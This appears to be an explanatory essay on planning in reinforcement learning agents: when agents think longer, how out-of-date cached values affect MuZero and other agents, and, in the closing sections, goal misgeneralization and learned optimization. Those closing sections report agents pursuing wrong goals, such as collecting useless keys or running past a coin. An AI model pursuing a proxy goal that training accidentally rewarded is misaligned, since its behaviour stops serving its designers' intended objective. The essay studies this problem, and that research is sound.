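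Thinking would clearly lose reward on the type of level the network trained on. The network solves 99.3% of new levels of that type, so thinking could help it solve at most another 0.7%. At 20 points for each extra level solved, that would add at most 0.14 points per level on average, less than a quarter of the reward lost by thinking.

Discounting strengthens the case against constant pausing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network with a discount factor of 0.97, which reduces a reward at the end of a 30-step solution to about 41% of its original value. A rescued level is then worth about 5.8 at the start instead of 20, and the 4.7-point rise is worth 0.27. The six penalties come almost immediately, so they still subtract 0.56. The pause also delays every later reward, reducing each by a further 17%.

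Thinking can still be worthwhile on particular levels. If solving a level the agent would otherwise fail is worth 20 without discounting, a pause that reduces reward by 0.6 is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of solving the level by more than three percentage points. If solving the level is worth only 11, the threshold is about 5.5 points. The results of giving the network six thinking steps on medium levels show that the gain on most levels is far below both thresholds.

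| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Failed before, solved now | 6.87% |
| Solved before, failed now | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower return | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

Thinking made no difference to the return in half of the levels, and it turned a success into a failure in 2.23%. An agent that knew which failures pausing would turn into successes, and paused only on those levels, would gain between 0.71 and 1.33 per level on average after subtracting the penalty for pausing. No agent could know this in advance, but a rough guess would be enough to do better than pausing on every level. If the agent paused on a quarter of levels and these contained two thirds of the net benefit, it would gain between 0.19 and 0.48.

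In the table, thinking also raised the return on far more solved levels than it lowered, which suggests a benefit that the calculation leaves out. Some of that improvement probably comes just from fewer move penalties, because the thinking steps replaced about three quarters of the early cycles, and every move in those cycles had incurred a penalty.

### Fixed budgets and learned budgets

MuZero doesn't make this calculation, because its designers fix the search budget in advance. Hamrick and colleagues used a budget of 25 simulations per move in their Sokoban experiment. If the search corrects about one move in 400, as the failure rates suggest, the agent runs around 10,000 simulations for each mistake it avoids. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that it may be prudent to skip search at test time in many standard environments. That would save the most computation, but the agent would lose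 the rare corrections that determine whether it solves a level.

The DRC network has learned to vary how much it thinks without being given an explicit choice about computation. It circles mostly early in a level and when its plan is worse than normal, which fits the calculation of when to think longer. But the method is crude, because the agent has to use ordinary moves to gain time and can do so only where it has room to walk around.

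Other researchers have trained agents to control an explicit planner. An early example is *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017), by Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues. Their agent chose a single action in a complicated physical system, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning decided how many times to try out an action in imagination first. The controller used more computation on harder problems. The agent's total loss, counting both errors and computation, was lower than that of agents with a fixed policy for how much to compute.

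*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives an agent much more control over how it plans. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model. At each step, it chooses which action to imagine and whether to go back to its real position and start another route. It sees a summary of what it has found so far, including the average and highest return after each possible first move. Only real moves earn reward, so the agent learns to search in ways that lead to better real moves.

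After 50 million frames of training, this agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the imaginary steps. It also learned to search differently from MCTS, for example by abandoning an imagined route as soon as it reached a position it could not undo. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 261% of the human level, compared with 102% without the model. However, in Guez and colleagues' original experiment, DRC(3,3) solved about 93% of Sokoban levels after the same amount of training, so a network can come close to this result without an explicit planner.

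Thinker's agent learns how to search but cannot choose how long to search, and Chung and colleagues list this fixed number of steps as a limitation. They found that 10 steps per move worked as well as 20 in Sokoban, so on average half of the 20 steps were unnecessary. In the Atari game Q*bert, where the player makes a real decision only once every five or more actions, imagining five steps ahead seemed to bring no advantage.

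*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) removed this limitation by adding an action that ends the search and giving the agent a small penalty for every step of computation. The test was a knapsack problem, in which the agent fills a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. A perfect solution earns 1, plus a bonus of 1 or 2 in two harder versions. The table compares the agent with the best of six fixed search lengths. The returns include the penalties.

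| Task | Penalty per step | Learned length: return | Steps per move | Best fixed length: return | Steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 7.9 | 0.962 | 19 |
| No bonus | 0.002 | 0.933 | 3.0 | 0.900 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 6.9 | 1.839 | 13 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 19.8 | 2.767 | 19 |
| Bonus of 2 | 0.002 | 2.710 | 8.8 | 2.643 | 13 |

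At moderate penalties, the agent with learned search earned slightly more than the fixed agent while searching between a third and two thirds as much. In the second row, its whole advantage comes from searching less. The fixed agent's return falls with the penalty at a rate that implies about 32 steps per game, so search penalties took about 0.064 off its return. If games were equally long for both agents, penalties took only about 0.021 off the other agent's return, and its choices of items were worth about 0.01 less than the fixed agent's.

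The fourth row shows a failure of training, not a flaw in letting the agent choose how long to search. The agent could have searched for nine steps before every move and earned 1.6, but it learned to search for fewer than four and earned 1.2. A heavy penalty may teach an agent to stop searching before it has learned to search well. The agent also did slightly worse than one with a fixed search length when computation was free and the bonus was 2, so having to decide how long to search can make learning harder.

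The experimenter chooses the size of these penalties. In *Finding the Time to Think*, the penalty for thinking comes from the game, because the ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving and the piece in Tetris keeps falling while the agent searches. A small network called a gate takes as input the board and the value estimate of an AlphaZero-style planner, then chooses whether to search for one, two, three or four frames. The planner's raw policy supplies the moves until the search is finished. The planner runs 32 simulations in every frame whatever the gate chooses, so a longer search uses no more computation per frame, but the planned move arrives later and is based on more simulations.

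The gate outperformed every fixed search length in Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake, and timed versions of Hex and Go. In the first three games, the improvement must come from choosing better moments for long searches, since average computation was the same. The gate is also a practical way to decide how long to think, because it needs only one pass through a small network, which takes far less time than a search.

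### Thinking in language models

Language-model agents face the same choice. They can output the next action directly or first write out a plan or a chain of reasoning, which takes many more tokens (the pieces of text a model generates one at a time). *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied Russell and Wefald's value of computation to this kind of reasoning.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, use a closely related formula for agents that already have a plan. The benefit of planning again is

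E[V(c, p<sub>new</sub>) − V(c, p<sub>old</sub>)]

where c is everything in the agent's context, p<sub>old</sub> is its existing plan, p<sub>new</sub> is the plan it would write, and V is the expected future reward when it follows each one. Against this they set the cost of the tokens, the delay, and a third cost that Russell and Wefald's formula does not single out. An agent that replans too often can keep switching between imperfect plans and finish none of them.

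The first experiments used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, without further training. It played Crafter, a survival game, and explored graphs in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It was prompted never to plan, to plan before every action, or to plan every few actions. Planning every few actions worked best in both tasks. In the graphs, the model backtracked most often when it planned before every action, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either every time or not at all.

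Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to make this decision. It first learned to imitate games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then practised Crafter by reinforcement learning with a penalty for the tokens it used for plans. The trained model scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, and generated 85% fewer tokens.

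Most of that saving can't be attributed to better timing, because the small model had practised the game and the large one had not. The planning model also clearly did better than a small model that went through the same two stages of training without plans, which is a fairer comparison. But the experiments did not include a model trained to plan at fixed intervals, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning when to plan and how much from planning at all. Without the imitation stage, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't.

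Raising the penalty on tokens made the trained model plan less without greatly reducing its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that training had moved some of the planning into the model's weights, which would be another case of amortization. But many of the written plans may never have helped much.

Reasoning models go further than these agents by learning to write long chains of reasoning before they respond. They learn this through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. As with MuZero, how much the extra thinking helps depends heavily on the task. Anthropic published scores with and without extended thinking when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Thinking raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 23% to 61%, but on a test of following instructions only from 91% to 93%. On BALROG, a collection of games for language-model agents, Paglieri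 and colleagues noted that reasoning models had so far shown only marginal gains over models that output the next action immediately.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks on which several reasoning models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. MuZero's performance also declines at very large search budgets, though probably for a different reason. A long search takes MuZero into positions where its model and values are unreliable, while a long chain of reasoning gives a language model more chances to treat a distraction as relevant. The researchers designed the tasks to reveal this problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

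Training can make the thinking more selective. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that generates imagined frames of a puzzle to see where a plan would lead. Before reinforcement learning, when the model imagined a second plan, the first had failed only 32% of the time. After training, it imagined a second plan only when the first had failed. It also explored slightly more alternatives when it branched, 1.95 on average instead of 1.70, without generating more imagined frames in total. These figures don't measure how often the model accepted a first plan that was going to fail, which is the more harmful mistake.

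*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes both this kind of thinking and search as local policy improvement, in which the agent uses computation on its current situation to find a better action than its policy would give immediately. The paper treats a thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but not the world. That description also fits the thinking steps of the Sokoban network.

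MuZero follows a search procedure that its designers wrote and runs it in a separate model, whereas a reasoning model generates its thoughts with the same network that produces its answer. Nothing requires the reasoning model to consider alternatives, predict their consequences or compare them. It may learn to do all three, as the puzzle model did, but it can also follow a single line of reasoning. Unlike standard MuZero, it can stop early on an easy question.

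MuZero trains its raw policy to copy the result of every search, whereas reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning mainly strengthens the chains that led to correct answers and does much less to train the model to give the same answers without them. A large drop in performance when a reasoning model stops thinking may therefore be more like the drop in TD-MPC2, whose policy never learned to copy its planner, than the small one in MuZero.

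## What happens when cached values are out of date?

An agent with out-of-date values keeps pursuing a reward that has disappeared until new experience corrects those values. Search doesn't reliably prevent this. In one test, MuZero adapted to a changed reward faster than an agent with no model, but not immediately. Two other agents that learn models failed to adapt in a later version of the test.

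### The revaluation test

Psychologists first used revaluation tests on animals. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food less desirable, and then watches whether the rat still presses. To make the food less desirable, the experimenter can feed the rat until it is full (*Predictive representations*, 2024) or pair the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride (*Navigation through the complex world*, 2023).

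The lever delivers no food during the final measurement, so the rat can't learn from new presses that the result is now worth less. The rat should stop pressing if it works out what pressing leads to, but continue if it relies on a stored value, because nothing has changed that value.

*Navigation through the complex world* reports that extensively trained animals often keep responding for a reward after it has lost its value. When researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the animals' actions remain sensitive to the loss of value. Both findings fit the model by Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which cached values control behavior after long training.

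An agent can pass this test without planning, however. It could cache where its behaviour usually leads, and store separately what each place is worth:

V(s) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the reward in situation s′, and M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. Researchers call M the successor representation. If R changes, V changes at once, without the agent imagining any paths. But if someone blocks a corridor, M is wrong until the agent relearns it. *Predictive representations* points out that the earlier animal experiments changed only the rewards, so either planning or a successor representation could explain their results.

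### A stale value inside a search

The return from each of MuZero's simulations includes a leaf value, so MuZero can fail a revaluation test even when its model is correct. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.97 has long followed a path that gives a reward of 1 on the tenth step. The designers remove that reward and put a reward of 0.5 three steps along another path. The agent's model already predicts both changes correctly, but its value function has not changed.

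The old path is now worth nothing, and the new path is worth 0.97² × 0.5 = 0.47, because discounting starts with the second step. A search that goes five steps along the old path finds no reward. The value function still predicts a reward of 1 on the fifth step after that, so the leaf value is 0.97⁴ = 0.885. The search returns 0.97⁵ × 0.885 = 0.76, the same value the agent expected before the change, so the agent takes the old path.

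Simulations that reach the tenth step include the corrected reward and return zero, assuming the agent predicts no further reward after that step. The search averages these returns with those from simulations that stopped earlier.

| Share of old-path simulations that reach the tenth step | Average return, old path | Return, new path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
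| 60% | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The new path looks better only when more than about 38% of the old path's simulations reach the tenth step. Each simulation adds at most one step to the tree, so even on a path with no branches, the first nine stop too early and return 0.76. The average falls below 0.47 on the 15th simulation. A path with branches would need many more simulations, because most would end on side routes. MuZero also chooses moves by visit counts, which take longer to change than the averages.

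If the model still predicts the old reward, every simulation returns 0.76 however deep it goes, and a larger budget can't help.

An agent that searches still relies on cached values, but for situations a few steps ahead rather than for its current one. Search corrects the error from an out-of-date value only if it extends far enough to reach the change and the agent's model predicts that change.

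### How MuZero did

Hamrick and colleagues note that planning when choosing an action has a reputation for helping agents adapt quickly to new situations. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a revaluation experiment for artificial agents. LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

Each environment has two endings, with rewards of 4 and 2. The agent first learns to head for the ending worth 4. The experimenters then cut that ending's reward to 1 and train the agent in a small area around that ending, which the agent cannot leave. It can learn there that the reward has fallen, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. Finally, they start the agent roughly midway between the endings. An ideal planner would go straight to the ending worth 2.

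The score adds up how much training the agent needs before it does so:

regret = Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − f<sub>i</sub>) · Δ

where f<sub>i</sub> is the share of test runs that reach the better ending in time at the i-th evaluation, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that adapts immediately has a regret of zero.

van Seijen and colleagues ran the test on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They compared MuZero with Sarsa(λ), which learns action values directly from experience and has no model. The table shows MuZero's results at the setting where it adapted best.

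| Agent | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| Ideal planner | – | 0 |

MuZero learned the task more slowly from scratch but adapted to the change much faster, so its model and search helped. It still needed a lot of new experience to correct its behaviour. With other settings, its regret after the change was as high as 6,120.

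Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference, perhaps because the endings are about 80 to 120 steps from the starting positions. A search of 50 simulations can't reach either ending, and a search of 100 could reach one only by following almost a single line. So at the start, MuZero's choice between the endings must depend on leaf values, as in the example above.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) explains why those leaf values stay out of date. MuZero trains its value function partly on search results that it saved when it collected the experience. While the agent is confined near the changed ending, it runs no new searches elsewhere, so the saved results for the rest of the environment still reflect the old reward. MuZero Reanalyze might reduce this problem by searching old positions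 again, but neither study included it.

Results from simpler agents, which keep a separate entry for every position in a grid, support this explanation. In van Seijen and colleagues' experiments, an agent that used its model to recompute the value of every position had a regret of zero. Another agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current position, and its regret was 1,720.

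The type of model also mattered. Regret was 1,680 with a model that predicted one step ahead, but 24,870 with one that predicted the result of two steps at once. The two-step model takes only the first action as input, so its prediction assumes that the agent will follow its usual policy on the second step. It had therefore stored the old behaviour along with the facts about the environment. The successor representation has a similar weakness, because M depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it.

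Partial replanning can be worse than none. In a similar grid tested by Wan and colleagues, Sarsa(λ) kept going to the devalued ending and collected its reward of 1. Two model-based agents updated their values only partly, mostly moved back and forth between the endings, and usually collected nothing.

### When the model is out of date

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from images, on a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for one of two targets. DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy and a value function. PlaNet has no policy or value function, and instead samples many sequences of actions, predicts their rewards, and carries out the start of the best one. PlaNet still failed to adapt, which suggests that stale values were not the only obstacle.

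Neither agent switched to the better target, because their models predicted the wrong rewards. Both agents learn from a large store of past experience, most of which still contained the old reward. DreamerV2 therefore kept overestimating the devalued target. It didn't switch even when it later trained in the whole environment for much longer than planned.

Clearing the store caused a different error. The agents then learned the correct reward for the devalued target but forgot the rewards everywhere else, because they had no recent experience of those areas. Neural networks often lose old knowledge this way when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

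An agent that used linear functions instead of neural networks avoided both errors. It updated its model as it went, replanned from stored positions it had visited, and reached nearly the best possible return on a version of Mountain Car. When Wan and colleagues gave a similar agent neural networks, it no longer adapted well.

Later work has tried to keep the old experience that is still useful. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old experience only near where new experience arrives. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes using several models that each cover part of the environment, and again finds that the ordinary versions of PlaNet and Dreamer fail to adapt. Both methods are meant to fix the model, but an agent like MuZero would also need to update its values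 for states far from the change.

### Recurrent networks without a planner

A recurrent network can use its internal state to adapt to new rewards without changing its weights. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on many rounds of a two-step task, then froze its weights and tested it.

In the two-step task, the agent first chooses left or right. Each choice usually leads to its own second situation but occasionally leads to the other one. Suppose the agent picks left, lands in the situation that usually follows right, and gets a reward there. An agent that simply reinforces rewarded choices will pick left again, whereas a planner will pick right because it is more likely to lead back to the reward. The frozen network behaved like the planner.

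Training had therefore stored a way of responding to new rewards, as well as particular answers. But this behaviour doesn't show that the network simulated the consequences of each choice. If rewards switch between only a few arrangements, a network could learn to recognize the current arrangement and store the best first choice for each one. An arrangement that never occurred in training would be a better test.

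No comparable reward test of the DRC network seems to exist. The network uses learned rules to build plans outward from boxes and targets, and its view of the board doesn't include the reward for filling a target. If an experimenter froze the weights and removed that reward, the network would almost certainly keep pushing boxes onto targets. We would learn little about planning from that result, because the network couldn't detect the change.

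A fairer test would show the network how much reward each target gives. For instance, researchers could train the network on levels with red and blue targets and a signal showing which colour gives more reward, then test it on new combinations of signals and layouts. If the network used the signal to choose between routes, it would be comparing outcomes in a way that nobody has yet found in the DRC.

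When the layout changed in Bush and colleagues' examples, the DRC found a way around every new wall that blocked its route. An agent that relied on a successor representation would struggle with a new wall but adjust at once to a new reward. The DRC seems to have the opposite strengths, because it recomputes how to reach a target but has probably cached the fact that targets are worth reaching.

### Can a useful means become a goal?

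A common worry in AI safety is that cached values could lead an agent to pursue something for its own sake that was at first useful only as a means. Reinforcement learning gives value to whatever reliably leads to reward. If a key opens a chest and the chest gives a reward of 1, situations in which the agent holds the key have a high value. According to the argument, the agent stores this value, or a habit of collecting keys, and stops working out what the keys are for. It then collects keys even when they are no longer useful, and if this continues, collecting keys has become one of its goals.

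The first part of this argument describes how value functions work. The claim that agents act on the stored result without recomputing it is true of a raw policy by definition, and the tests above show that it is partly true of MuZero. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents pursue a means after it stops being useful, and whether they keep doing so.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game built to test the first of these. An agent walks through mazes and gets a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode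 trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent still acts capably in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The example fits the argument well, but the agent's stored preference for keys was too general, rather than outdated by a change the agent failed to notice. Every key in training could open a chest, so the agent never had a reason to learn when to stop collecting them. The preference was accurate for the training mazes but not for the test mazes. The agent also didn't learn during the test, so the result can't show whether the preference would have lasted if it had.

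Their best-known example, CoinRun, is less relevant. An agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. The coin had always been at the end during training, but reaching the end was never a means of getting it.

An agent's behaviour can conflict with its stored values, as it did in CoinRun. The value function, which was used to help train the policy, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. The policy alone chose the moves, so the agent didn't act on its stored values. Anyone who claims that a cached value has become a goal therefore needs to specify whether they mean the value function or the policy. In MuZero, both affect the choice of move, because the search uses the value function to evaluate leaf positions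 and the policy as a prior over moves.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar attraction to keys in a language model that moved through a grid. The model reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. When the experimenters removed the door, the useless key still influenced its behaviour. The cause is probably different, though, because a language model may have learned from text that keys in games are usually worth picking up.

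### Does experience correct the mistake?

A stale estimate should fall if the agent keeps learning and the expected reward doesn't arrive. Suppose each trip along the old path in the earlier example moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the true return of zero. After five trips, the estimate has fallen from 0.76 to 0.45, and the agent switches to the new path. Because the agent no longer visits the old path, the estimate stays wrong but does no more harm. A lasting goal, by contrast, would continue to shape the agent's behaviour even after the reward had failed to arrive many times.

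Experiments with varied training suggest that experience can prevent these errors. In CoinRun, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training with coins spread over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But these agents had varied levels throughout training, so the experiments don't show how easily an agent can unlearn a wrong goal.

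*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to testing persistence. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them for another three million steps on a different object. Afterwards, they let the agents choose between pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that never appeared in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

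An agent's early preferences can interfere with what it learns later. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for colours and shapes that weren't part of the new goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

However, the second-stage mazes in this analysis contained only the new goal, so the agents could never lose reward by approaching the old object. Their preferences survived this training, but the analysis doesn't show whether they would survive training that contradicted them. The objects were also goals themselves in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't show a means turning into an end.

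Contradictory experience may also be too rare to change what the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels, and training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the goals call for different behaviour in 1% of levels, an agent that fails completely in all of them loses at most 0.01 in average return.

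One recommendation is to choose training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so that an agent with the wrong goal meets more of the levels that expose the error. In experiments, this led to less goal misgeneralization than choosing levels at random, but didn't always prevent it. A mistaken preference can thus last a long time because training rarely penalizes it, without the agent doing anything to protect it.

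### A value is not yet a reward

An outdated value may send an agent on a pointless trip to get a key, but even if the value is never corrected, it doesn't make holding the key rewarding in itself. MuZero's return formula counts the cached value once, at the end of an imagined path. If holding the key has a value of 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.97, waiting one step while still holding it returns only 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.87, so the formula gives the agent no reason to wait.

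The result changes if a value is treated as a reward, which the agent can collect at every step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a reward of M before returning to the common state. If M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a cycle averages 102 steps and has a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

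Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the agent a reward of 1 in the intermediate state, because that state leads to the goal. Under this reward, staying there forever yields 1 per step, while completing the cycle yields only 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues write about reward functions learned from human choices, which can reward things people find useful as if people wanted them for their own sake. They don't claim that an agent's own value function turns into a reward. Their example shows how much harm this would do if it happened, but the argument about cached values still needs evidence that it does happen.

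### Learned objectives or learned dispositions?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training could produce a network that searches for plans that serve its own internal objective. That objective might be something that only correlated with reward in training, such as having many keys. Such an agent could find new and effective ways to pursue the wrong goal. The main reply is that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching for plans. Langosco and colleagues make this point themselves and say that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimizers.

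Alex Turner offers a different account in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it but needn't become the agent's goal. The agent's values are then a set of learned dispositions, such as moving towards keys when they are in view. On this account, the agent in the key mazes never calculated what a key was worth, so it cannot have miscalculated it. The main objection is that this account fits agents that act from a trained policy better than agents like MuZero, whose search adds up predicted rewards and favours actions with higher totals.

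The evidence on planning is mostly relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' view, and only weakly. The DRC shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network that plans internally, which their argument requires. Taufeeque and colleagues studied it partly for this reason, hoping that work on how networks represent objectives would help detect or correct wrong goals. But they found no separate value for each plan, and the network's tendency to push boxes onto targets seems to be part of the same rules that build its routes. That looks more like one of Turner's dispositions than an explicit objective. MuZero does compare plans by their expected return, but its designers wrote that search, so it is not an example of a network learning to optimize on its own.
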